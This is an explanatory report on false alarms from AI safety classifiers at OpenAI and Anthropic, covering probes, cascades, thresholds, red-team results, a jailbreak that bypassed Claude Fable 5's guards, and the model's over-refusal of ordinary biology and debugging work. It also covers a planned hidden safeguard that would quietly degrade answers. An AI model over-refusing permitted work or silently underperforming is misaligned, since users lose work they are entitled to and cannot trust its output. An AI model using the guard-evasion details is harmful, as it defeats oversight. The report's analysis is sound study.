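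OpenAI writes that it favoured recall over precision, that the monitors will sometimes block safe uses, and that it considers over-refusal more likely than a leak. Its red-teaming supports this. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked an early version of the system and sent in 179 submissions, 25 of them about needless caution in safe conversations about biology. OpenAI had asked them to look for dangerous answers, so they probably saw more cases of needless caution than they reported. The count isn't a rate, and it doesn't separate the monitors' blocks from the model's own refusals.

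In August 2025 OpenAI put the same monitors around the reasoning versions of GPT-5. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reprints the July figures and explains that it ran no new tests because the monitors had not changed. But the traffic had changed, and ordinary chat may contain more or less biology than the work people gave an agent. In the 5% example, if biology's share fell to 2%, the topic classifier's precision would drop from 74% to about 52% with no change in the classifier.

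GPT-5 was also the first model with this rating that OpenAI sold to developers through its API, which lets other companies' software call the model. OpenAI may withhold every answer to a flagged user until the monitors have checked it, and may ban the user after review. A false alarm could therefore delay a person's later requests too. To test its enforcement process, OpenAI had run two days of traffic from the ChatGPT agent red-teamers through it, and staff reviewed and banned all the active accounts. The test shows that the process catches people attacking the system, but it included no accounts of ordinary biologists, so it does not show how often the process would ban them.

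OpenAI planned a different kind of exemption from Anthropic's. Its Life Science Research Special Access Program, still being built when GPT-5 came out, would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use questions while the monitors continued to block weaponization. This suits the categories well because the researchers most affected are those whose work counts as high-risk dual use. Vetted access later extended to whole models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model available only to trusted organisations.

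### The multiples announced with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, again under ASL-3. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the company writes that it had reduced false positives "by a factor of ten since we originally described them", and by a factor of two since the release of Opus 4 in May. It names no starting rate, unit or sample. The January paper contained three candidates for the starting rate, and they lead to very different results:

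| Possible starting rate | Implied rate at Opus 4 | Implied rate at Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (prototype) | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| 1.74% (retrained CBRN guards) | 0.35% | 0.17% |
| 0.38 points (chemical-weapons guards) | 0.076 points | 0.038 points |

The first row is hard to believe, because a guard that stopped nearly 9% of traffic would have affected more than a "narrow range" of it. The last row is also doubtful, because it would put Sonnet 4.5's guards below the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported a few months later for a new design meant to be a clear improvement. The middle row fits best, but this is guesswork, and the guards had meanwhile switched from covering chemical weapons to covering biological ones and perhaps all four kinds.

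Anthropic also published no catch rate alongside the multiples, so readers can't tell whether the guard became more accurate or only more lenient.

Anthropic introduced a fallback in the same announcement. When the guard interrupted a conversation, the user could continue it with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that Anthropic considered less dangerous in CBRN subjects. The guard is meant to withhold what the newer model can do beyond the older one, so passing the question down loses little security. After a false alarm, a user with a harmless question could now get a weaker answer instead of none. The difference in quality depends on the task. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, Anthropic reported scores of 42.2% for Sonnet 4 and 61.4% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic relied on fallback much more heavily in 2026.

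In a footnote, Anthropic adds that customers in cybersecurity and biological research could ask their account teams to put them on an allowlist in the meantime. The mention of cybersecurity suggests that security work was also triggering the classifiers, even though the announcement says they mainly target CBRN weapons.

### Who gets the flags

First-hand accounts from biologists and chemists are scarce for 2025, and the nearest evidence comes from programmers. SC Media, summarising reporting by The Register, describes complaints about wrongful flags on the GitHub page of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The complaints had risen sharply since October 2025 and passed 30 in April 2026. Computational structural biology was among the blocked work. Thirty complaints in a month is very few for a popular product, but few people file a report when they can rephrase the question or open a competitor's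 app. Bench biologists with the same trouble are also unlikely to report it on GitHub, which is mainly used by programmers. The complaints concern a classifier that enforces Anthropic's general usage policy, which may not be the CBRN guard.

These complaints do not contradict the companies' claims, because a low average is compatible with a very high rate for a few people. The rate for any group follows from its share of the flags and its share of the traffic:

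group's flag rate = average flag rate × (group's share of flags / group's share of traffic)

Suppose a guard flags 0.1% of messages on average, and biologists are 1% of users, send 1% of the messages and receive half of the flags. Of a million messages, the guard flags 1,000. Biologists receive 500 of those flags on 10,000 messages, a rate of 5%, while everyone else receives the other 500 on 990,000 messages, a rate of about 0.05%. Biologists are therefore flagged 99 times as often as other users, even though the product's maker can truthfully advertise a rate of 0.1%.

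If flags were independent, a biologist who sent 30 messages in an afternoon would have a 79% chance of at least one block, compared with 1.5% for an accountant. Real flags cluster, so the blocks would be concentrated among some of those biologists.

In the same example, Anthropic could halve the 1,000 flags without lowering the biologists' 5% rate, by removing only flags on people outside biology. A tenfold cut would guarantee biologists a lower rate, because only 100 flags would remain, and even if all of them fell on biologists, the rate would be 1%.

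Anthropic openly accepted such a burden on biology users in 2026, when it blocked almost all biology queries on a new model so that it could release the model to users in other fields. The flag rate within biology is missing for 2025, though OpenAI was well placed to publish it. Its topic classifier already identified biology conversations, so the company only had to count how many the reasoning monitor then blocked.

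## Judging the whole exchange in two stages: the classifiers of January 2026

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues described the guards Anthropic had built to replace the previous year's design, work they also presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of queries on live traffic and used 3.5% of the older design's computation, and attacks succeeded against it less often than against any other system they tested. The savings in computation are easy to explain. The drop in refusals is harder to credit to the new design, because the team's rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries in live use.

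### One guard for the prompt and the answer

An answer can look harmless until it is read with the prompt, so the team replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. Their input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, already worked well when it read the prompt together with the answer so far, so they used it unchanged. The system stores the computation for the prompt and reuses it, which avoids processing a long prompt again for every batch of new tokens. The exchange classifier still required about 50% more compute than the older pair, which used a smaller model to read the answers.

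A guard that sees the prompt might also raise fewer false alarms. Suppose a farm manager asks which of his pesticides give off poisonous gas if they mix, so that he can store them apart. The answer is a list of chemical pairs, which looks much more dangerous without his question. The exchange classifier refused less live traffic than the older pair, 0.038% against 0.073%, with both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. But one guarded Claude Opus 4 and the other Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose users may ask different things. The team doesn't report running both guards on the same live traffic.

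### A first stage that can afford mistakes

To reduce compute, Anthropic turned the exchange classifier into a cascade, in which the more accurate model runs only on what a model that uses less compute has flagged. OpenAI's monitors for ChatGPT agent already had two stages, but their first stage checks whether the topic is biology. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak, so an ordinary biology question need not reach the second.

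Suppose a home brewer asks how to grow a larger yeast culture, and the first stage flags the question because it resembles a request about growing something worse. The second stage reads the exchange and clears it. The brewer gets his answer and never learns that anything happened. If the first stage had been the whole guard, he would have got a refusal. The arithmetic is a product:

share refused = share escalated × share of escalated exchanges that the second stage flags

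A single guard that is allowed to refuse only 0.05% of traffic needs a threshold above 99.95% of all scores. The first stage of a cascade can flag 5% or 10% of traffic, so its threshold can be much lower. At a low threshold, even a weak classifier catches most attacks.

When the second stage alone makes the final decision, as in the team's first cascade, adding a first stage can't create false alarms, because the cascade refuses an exchange only if the second stage would have refused it anyway. The risk is that the first stage will miss a harmful exchange, which the second stage then never sees. The team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its own tests, and accepted that about 10% of ordinary traffic would be escalated too.

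The first-stage model was about a third the size of the second, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. If running the second stage on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 0.43, with 1/3 for the first stage and 0.1 for the second. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, so any further large saving had to come from there. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The newer second-stage model and better engineering alone gave a threefold saving, more than half of that improvement.

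### Linear probes

A separate guard model starts again from the text and computes activations of its own. A linear probe reuses the ones the guarded model has already produced, a list of numbers for each token at each layer of the network. At each token t it calculates

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at that token, W is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training sets only W and b. The result z_t, called a logit, can be any number, and the function σ turns it into a probability. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, −4 gives about 2%, and +12 gives more than 99.99%.

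Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference in compute with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on all 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Detectors that use little compute are usually weak. An earlier Anthropic post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. The January 2026 probe did better. The team trained it on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, using a larger guard's scores as labels, and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people attacking earlier systems. It stopped more attacks than the small first-stage model and almost as many as the guard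 based on Haiku 4.5. About 1.4% of the attacks got past it when it read all the layers, and more did when it read fewer. Since the weights fit one model's activations, Anthropic presumably has to train a new probe for every model it protects.

### Averaging over sixteen tokens

The output classifier of 2025 stopped an answer as soon as one token scored above the threshold. The probe's training instead uses the average of the last 16 logits:

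z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Take the gardener whose answer about castor plants mentions ricin. Suppose that word gets a logit of +12 and the fifteen tokens before it get −4 each. The average is

(12 + 15 × (−4)) / 16 = −48 / 16 = −3

which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. With a threshold anywhere near 50%, the probe does not flag the answer, while a rule that looked at the highest single token would have flagged it with near certainty. Five tokens at +12 among the sixteen would push the average above zero, so a passage that keeps returning to the poison would still get flagged.

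The team tried several window lengths and found that 16 tokens stopped the most attacks. Shorter windows let single words through, and longer ones presumably dilute a short harmful passage.

The deployed probe uses a slightly different average, because a true 16-token window would require the system to remember 16 numbers for every conversation. A moving average needs only one:

new average = α × new logit + (1 − α) × old average

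How well this protects the gardener depends on α. If the old average is −4 and the next token scores +12, the new average is 16α − 4, which is positive when α is above 0.25. Cunningham and colleagues don't publish their value. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from the same month, uses α = 0.5, taken from Anthropic's earlier work on probes. At that setting, the ricin token would raise the average to +4, and the probe would flag the answer because of one word.

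### A training loss that tolerates harmless openings

The second change to the probe's training is meant to stop it giving suspicious scores to harmless openings, as the loss of 2025 encouraged. The new loss gives each position a weight that depends on its score:

loss = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

BCE is the same penalty as before, y is the label of the whole exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The team set τ to 1, so a position that scores +4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4.

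Suppose a harmful answer opens with 100 tokens about laboratory safety, which score −4, and continues with 100 harmful tokens, which score +4. With equal weights, the opening would get half the weight, and training would push its scores up. With the new weights, it gets about 0.03%, so training puts almost no pressure on the probe to raise those scores.

The same weights penalize false alarms on harmless answers more heavily. For example, if an answer has 600 scored positions, all at −4 except one at +4, the loss with equal weights is about 0.025, because the 599 good scores outweigh the bad one. With the new weights, the bad position carries 83% of the total weight and the loss is about 3.3, more than a hundred times as high. This example is simplified, since averaged scores change more gradually. The heavier penalty suits a guard that stops the answer at the first flag, because a single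 false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and together they reduced it further. They also beat the running-maximum loss of 2025. In all these tests, the team set the threshold so that every probe refused 0.1% of WildChat, then counted successful attacks. The experiments therefore show how much more harm the probe caught for the same number of false alarms. The team could have used the same data to calculate how many false alarms the two changes would remove at a fixed catch rate, but it doesn't report this.

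### The final score

In the production system the probe reads every exchange while the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The system refuses if the combined score passes a second threshold. It still uses the probe's score at this point because the probe and the external classifier make different mistakes, and averaging detectors helps most when their errors differ. On the attack data, the probe's rankings agreed less with the Haiku guard's than two external guards' rankings agreed with each other. The team chose the best weights using its test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

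Cunningham and colleagues measured agreement between the probe and the classifier only on attacks. For over-flagging, it matters more whether the two also disagree about harmless text, because averaging them cancels false alarms only when they do. The deployment figures suggest that they often disagree about such text.

The combined score can also turn a probe's mistake into a wrongful refusal. Suppose a virologist's harmless question gets +3 from the probe, and the refusal threshold is 0. The classifier then has to score the exchange below about −3.7, a probability of harm under 3%, for it to pass. A score of −2, which means the exchange is probably harmless, would still lead to a refusal. In the earlier cascade, where the second stage decided by itself, −2 would have cleared her question. These numbers are illustrative, since Anthropic doesn't publish the real thresholds.

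### A month on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. At those rates, 1,000,000 exchanges would lead to about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so the second stage would clear about 99% of what it receives.

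If the system refused every exchange that crossed the probe's first threshold, it would refuse 5.5% of traffic, about three times the rate of the retrained CBRN guards of 2025. The second stage reduces the refusal rate to 0.05%. Users whose exchanges it clears get the same answer they would have received if the probe had not flagged them.

A second stage that reads one exchange in 18 could use up to 18 times as much compute per exchange as a guard that reads everything, for the same total. Anthropic could therefore have used a much larger classifier with better knowledge of advanced chemistry and biology, which Sharma and colleagues had named as the likely remedy for false alarms on hard science questions. It kept a Haiku-sized model instead, which used less compute. Anthropic estimates the total compute overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

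The rate measured in a shadow deployment is probably a little too low, because nobody receives a refusal. When the guard blocks a harmless question, the person will often rephrase it and try again, and each attempt can produce another flag.

### Four systems side by side

The team also reports refusal rates on live traffic for three other designs: its rebuilt version of the older pair, the single exchange classifier and the first cascade. It had invited people to attack all four designs and counted the serious weaknesses they found. A weakness was serious if one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

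| System | Running cost (older design = 100) | Live queries refused | Attack queries | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

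The final system refused 500 queries per million, more than the two designs before it, the exchange classifier (380) and the cascade (360). Cunningham and colleagues consider it the best compromise of the four, and it used only about an eighth of the cascade's computation and a fortieth of the exchange classifier's. For users, though, it was slightly worse than the cascade, with about 140 more refusals per million queries.

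The team doesn't explain the increase. One cause may be the probe's large share in the final score. Another may be differences in traffic. An appendix describes the refusal rates as coming from each system's first week after deployment, so the four rates would come from different weeks, and probably from users of different Claude models. That description seems to conflict with the main text, which gives the 0.05% as the result of a month in shadow deployment, though both periods may have produced the same figure.

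With samples as large as a week of Claude's traffic, a gap between 0.036% and 0.050% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a change in what people were asking could easily explain it.

The counts of weaknesses, by contrast, are so small that chance matters a lot. If the older pair and the exchange classifier were equally hard to attack, a split at least as favourable to the exchange classifier as 13 to 2 would still occur about a quarter of the time, given the number of attack queries each received. The figure is about 15% for the older pair and the final system. The one weakness found in the final system gives no basis for saying whether it is harder to attack than the cascade.

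Pooling the three newer designs gives a firmer result. They had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. If the designs were equally robust, a gap this large would occur less than 5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the later tests offered larger prizes, replaced half the questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the comparison probably understates the newer designs' advantage.

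Outside the paid programme, expert testers using automated tools found universal jailbreaks against the first cascade, with substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreaks against the final system after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Testers found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find.

### How much of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% is real

Anthropic's announcement describes the new rate as an 87% drop from the original system. That is the ratio of 0.05 to 0.38, and the two numbers differ in nearly everything except the name of the company:

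| | 0.38 points, January 2025 | 0.05%, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the team counted | refusals that the guards added to the model's own | all queries that the guards flagged |
| Unit | conversation | query |
| Sample | 5,000 conversations of Free and Pro users | a month of traffic in shadow deployment |
| Weapons covered | chemical | all CBRN |
| Model guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
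| Limit for setting the thresholds | up to 0.5 points added on multi-turn WildChat, with looser limits on two other sets | 0.1% of WildChat for the three earlier systems, not restated for this one |

Some of these differences, such as counting by query instead of by conversation, make the new figure look too good. The traffic may also have changed. If the December sample included coding tools that send hundreds of requests per session, nearly all about code, those requests would have lowered the average without helping anyone who asks about chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues don't break the traffic down by product.

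Other differences work against the new system, whose 0.05% is a total, not an increase, and covers all four kinds of weapon.

The rebuilt older design is a better comparison because its guards covered the same four subjects and the team also counted its refusals by query. It refused 0.073% of queries, so the final system's rate is about a third lower, rather than the 87% claimed in the announcement. Even the smaller drop is uncertain because the two systems guarded different models.

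Most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore came between two versions of the same basic design, an input classifier and an output classifier trained on synthetic data. One likely reason is a stricter threshold. The team allowed the rebuilt pair 0.1% on WildChat, a fifth of the half a percentage point allowed in 2025, and the refusal rate on live traffic fell by about the same factor. The close match is partly luck, because the units differ, but Anthropic seems to have lowered the refusal rate mainly by setting a stricter limit.

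A stricter limit on refusals normally lets more attacks through, and the rebuilt pair had 13 weaknesses, the most of the four systems. Four of these were attacks that got at least half-detailed answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. The newer designs seem to have restored the protection that the older one had to give up to reach the same refusal rate. This benefits users, because a company whose guard is both lenient and weak will eventually tighten it.

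The shared limit on WildChat also explains why the four live rates are so close. A threshold that flags 0.1% of WildChat flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of Claude's traffic, regardless of the classifier's design. Anthropic could have settled the matter by running the 2025 chemical-weapons guards, with their original thresholds, on the same month of traffic as the new system.

### Who gets the remaining false alarms

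The probe flagged more harmless science requests than the external classifiers did when both were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in one sentence and give no figure. As with the guards of 2025, such errors would barely affect a refusal rate measured on general conversation. The second stage must clear many of these requests, but the probe also supplies 55% of the final score.

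Sharma and colleagues published false-positive rates on graduate-level chemistry questions for the 2025 guards, but the 2026 paper has no such test for the final system. The average refusal rate still limits what share of advanced biology and chemistry queries the system could refuse. If these made up 1% of queries, a system that refuses 0.05% of all queries could refuse at most 5% of them, and only if it refused nothing else. If they made up 0.1%, it could refuse up to half.

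Google's test gives some idea of how probes treat specialists in another field. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they checked them on several kinds of harmless text:

| Detector | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Very long coding prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed |
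|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of the whole text | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average (α = 0.5) | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a guard | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The harmless security questions include requests to explain a famous breach or to check one's own code for security holes. Every detector flagged them at least nine times as often as ordinary coding prompts. Judging by the percentages, the set contained only 61 conversations, but the difference between 46 flagged and 5 flagged is too large to be due to chance.

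The first two rows differ only in how they combine the token scores. Averaging over the whole text dilutes the score of a short attack in a long prompt. Taking the highest moving average catches the attack, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it also picks up some harmless stretch that scores high. The probe Google selected takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It raises false alarms on 1.2% of long prompts and misses few attacks.

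These results don't show that Anthropic's probe has the same trouble with long texts. Anthropic trained its probe differently and for different harms, and the probe flagged only 5.5% of real traffic. But Anthropic's published tests against attacks used exchanges cut to at most 20,000 tokens, so they provide little evidence about longer ones.

Google's results on security questions depend partly on how heavily it weighted different users' false alarms. To set the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5 and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. Ordinary users far outnumber security engineers, so some difference in weight is reasonable. But a weight 25 times smaller leads to a threshold that flags engineers fairly often, which Kramár and colleagues openly accept. Anthropic's limit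 on WildChat has a similar effect on virologists, though it sets no explicit weight for them.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the probe passes prompts with low scores, blocks those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a Gemini model. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or the model alone, though the error bars were wide. If a specialist's harmless question gets a very high score from the probe, this cascade blocks it without a second check, whereas in Anthropic's design a high score always triggers the second classifier.

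Google used the findings when it put probes into live versions of Gemini, but it has not published their flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the remaining false alarms on Claude by training on data that looks more like real traffic and on generated examples close to the line between allowed and forbidden content.

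## False alarms after the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with guard classifiers that covered whole subjects, such as biology. Its earlier guards had covered only help with weapons. In its launch post, Anthropic warned that the new guards would sometimes catch harmless requests and estimated that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Five months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had reported a rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's new weapons guard, but that guard covered much less, so both figures can be right.

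### Which requests the classifiers covered

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity guards switched off, only to selected organisations that defend important software. In April, Anthropic had kept an earlier model of this class from the public because it was skilled at hacking.

The classifiers announced at launch covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In cybersecurity, they covered exploitation, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack, and other offensive work such as scouting a network. In biology and chemistry, they covered most requests. The older guards against biological and chemical weapons kept running alongside the new classifiers, according to the system card, which reports the model's safety tests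 (Anthropic, 2026).

When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. For developers using Fable 5 through the API, the system by default blocked the request and returned a reason code, and the developer had to arrange a fallback. If a clinic had built a patient information tool on the API without a fallback, a patient who asked it what anaemia is could have got no answer.

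Anthropic gave two reasons for making the guards cover so much of biology. It worried that well-resourced groups might use the model for risky research, and the model had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of this class predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill helps people design gene therapies and could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic acknowledged that the guards were too broad and said it had prioritised an early release.

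### Under 5% of sessions and 0.05% of queries

The two rates probably differ mostly because the guards covered different subjects. The January 2026 guard screened for requests for help with CBRN weapons, which almost nobody makes. If one query in 100 concerns biology or chemistry, a guard that blocks nearly all of them flags about 1% of queries, or 20 times the January rate, even before counting cybersecurity. The weapons guard inside Fable 5 could still have been flagging 0.05% of queries.

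The units differ too. A session counts as affected if it contains at least one fallback. If every session had ten requests, a session rate of 5% could correspond to anywhere from 0.5% of requests, if each affected session had one flag, to 5%, if every request in those sessions was flagged. If every session had 100 requests, the low end would be 0.05%, the same as the earlier figure. Long coding sessions can reach 100 requests, but few chats do, so the difference in units alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

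Cunningham and colleagues had tuned three of their four systems to refuse 0.1% of the harmless WildChat conversations. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately chose thresholds that produce more false alarms, which is easier to accept when a flagged user still gets an answer.

Anthropic published the 5% figure on launch day, so it must be based on use before the public release. Those early users may have asked about different things than the public did.

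Fewer than 5% of sessions contained any fallback, but that average also doesn't describe sessions with biology questions. Anthropic later wrote that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so the fallback rate in those sessions must have been close to 100%. They therefore can't have made up much more than 5% of all sessions.

### What users ran into

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and getting an answer from Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. We can't estimate a false alarm rate from one question, but this one shows that the classifier flagged even a very basic biology question.

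According to a blog post by the software company Hyrax (2026), a user named Famulare found that the names of connected tools and words in the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, could trigger the classifier regardless of what the user asked. For example, if a public health team has connected a tool called "outbreak-tracker", that name could cause a request to fix a spelling mistake to be flagged. Since the same text accompanies each request, one team might have nearly all its requests flagged while a similar team has none flagged. Hyrax advised teams in security, genomics and machine learning infrastructure to expect more false alarms than other users.

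Hyrax also pointed out that if a company's security policy approves only Fable 5 for a task, a session that Opus 4.8 quietly serves may break the policy even when the output is just as good.

*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or the system sent them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate varied widely by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench, where a published score for Fable 5 would have been a score for Opus 4.8. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, gives a fallback rate of only 2% for tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but does not show where the number comes from.

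Unlike the anecdotes, these rates were properly measured, but only on test questions. A benchmark of hard programming problems can trigger a fallback on every question even if people who use the same model to plan holidays never see one.

Under another launch rule, Anthropic kept all traffic to the model for 30 days. The company said it did this partly to find and reduce false positives. But the rule led some testers to withhold their private test questions, and these testers were among the outsiders best placed to measure false positives.

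### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic's original system card described a fourth safeguard, for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train a model on large amounts of text or designing AI chips. Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness on such requests and that, unlike the other safeguards, this one "will not be visible to the user", according to the wording preserved in a launch-day comment in Hacker News' *System Card* thread.

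The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes some of the safeguard's methods, including modifying the prompt and using steering vectors. Steering vectors are lists of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Tech Jacks Solutions describes the safeguard as a silent switch to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had written that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model, so it would have kept answering, but less well.

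Anthropic's reason was that the model might speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop the companies most willing to break them. Anthropic also admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was. It expected the classifiers not to affect the vast majority of AI research.

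Understanding AI reports that AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Lambert also said that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". Critics feared that academics would no longer be able to benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research.

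The critics had a strong case, because a false alarm does much more harm when it is kept secret. Suppose a doctoral student is testing a cheaper way to train small language models, and a classifier mistakes her work for frontier development. If she is told that Opus 4.8 answered instead, she can rephrase the request or use another company's model. If Fable 5 silently gives her slightly worse code, she may conclude that her method doesn't work, and she can't complain about a false alarm she doesn't know happened. Outside researchers couldn't have estimated the false-positive rate either, so the public would have depended on Anthropic's own count. Even users whom the classifier never flagged would have had reason to wonder whether each disappointing answer had been made worse on purpose.

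Anthropic backed down late on the evening of 10 June, a day after the launch. It kept the classifier but now visibly sent these flagged requests to Opus 4.8, like the others. The system card's list of changes records the revision under 11 June. The change by itself would not have reduced false alarms on AI researchers, but it let them see each one.

### A jailbreak report and a stricter classifier

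On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred Anthropic from serving them to foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the guards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating one.

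Anthropic played down the finding. In its own tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but warned that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

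It did not say how much more often. A personal blog, rentierdigital, reports a test by BridgeMind, a benchmark project that reran its coding tasks the day after the model came back. The system rerouted 9 of 12 debugging tasks to Opus 4.8, and BridgeMind scored those as zero. The debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The size of that drop is hard to interpret because the score can't be a simple average of the tasks, since three perfect answers out of twelve would average only 25. The share of tasks rerouted is easier to use, but with so few tasks its 95% interval runs from about 43% to 95%, and it applies only to tasks like these. Even 43% is far more than a programmer would tolerate.

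A likely cause is that debugging resembles the behaviour in the Amazon report. People asking what is wrong with a piece of code send much the same requests as people looking for vulnerabilities in it, and what is wrong is often a vulnerability.

In the same post, Anthropic explained that many of Fable 5's false alarms were deliberate. It sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.8 and a jailbreak disguises it well enough to bring the score down to 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 would let the disguised request through. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would stop it, but would also stop a network administrator's question about a firewall that scores 0.45.

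A wide margin is supposed to make small breaches unimportant, since an attacker who gets slightly past the guard reaches only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic classed the Amazon technique as a minor breach of this kind, but it still led to the model going off sale for more than two weeks, and the fix caused more false alarms. If a company has to defend its margin as firmly as it blocks dangerous requests, each breach will lead it to lower the threshold for flagging, and ordinary programmers will face most of the extra false alarms.

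### Whether the caution was worth its cost

Before the launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that building cybersecurity safeguards that were both strong and precise enough was a major challenge. To its knowledge, no developer had built safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally. Anthropic could release the model with crude safeguards or hold it back. In August, it estimated that waiting for a better biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

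A precise guard is also hard to build for biology. Anthropic's example is the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Either a drug company or a poisoner could ask how to isolate such a component, and a sophisticated attacker will try to sound like the drug company. When a missed attack could be catastrophic, it can be right to set a threshold that flags many honest chemists.

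Falling back to Opus 4.8 makes false alarms less harmful to users, but how much it helps depends on the request. Opus 4.8 answers "What is protein?" as well as Fable 5 does, so that false alarm did the user almost no harm, though it also protected nobody. Fable 5 may be much better at a long debugging job or a drug design problem, which is why Anthropic wanted to restrict it there. False alarms therefore hurt users most on the work for which they would have chosen Fable 5.

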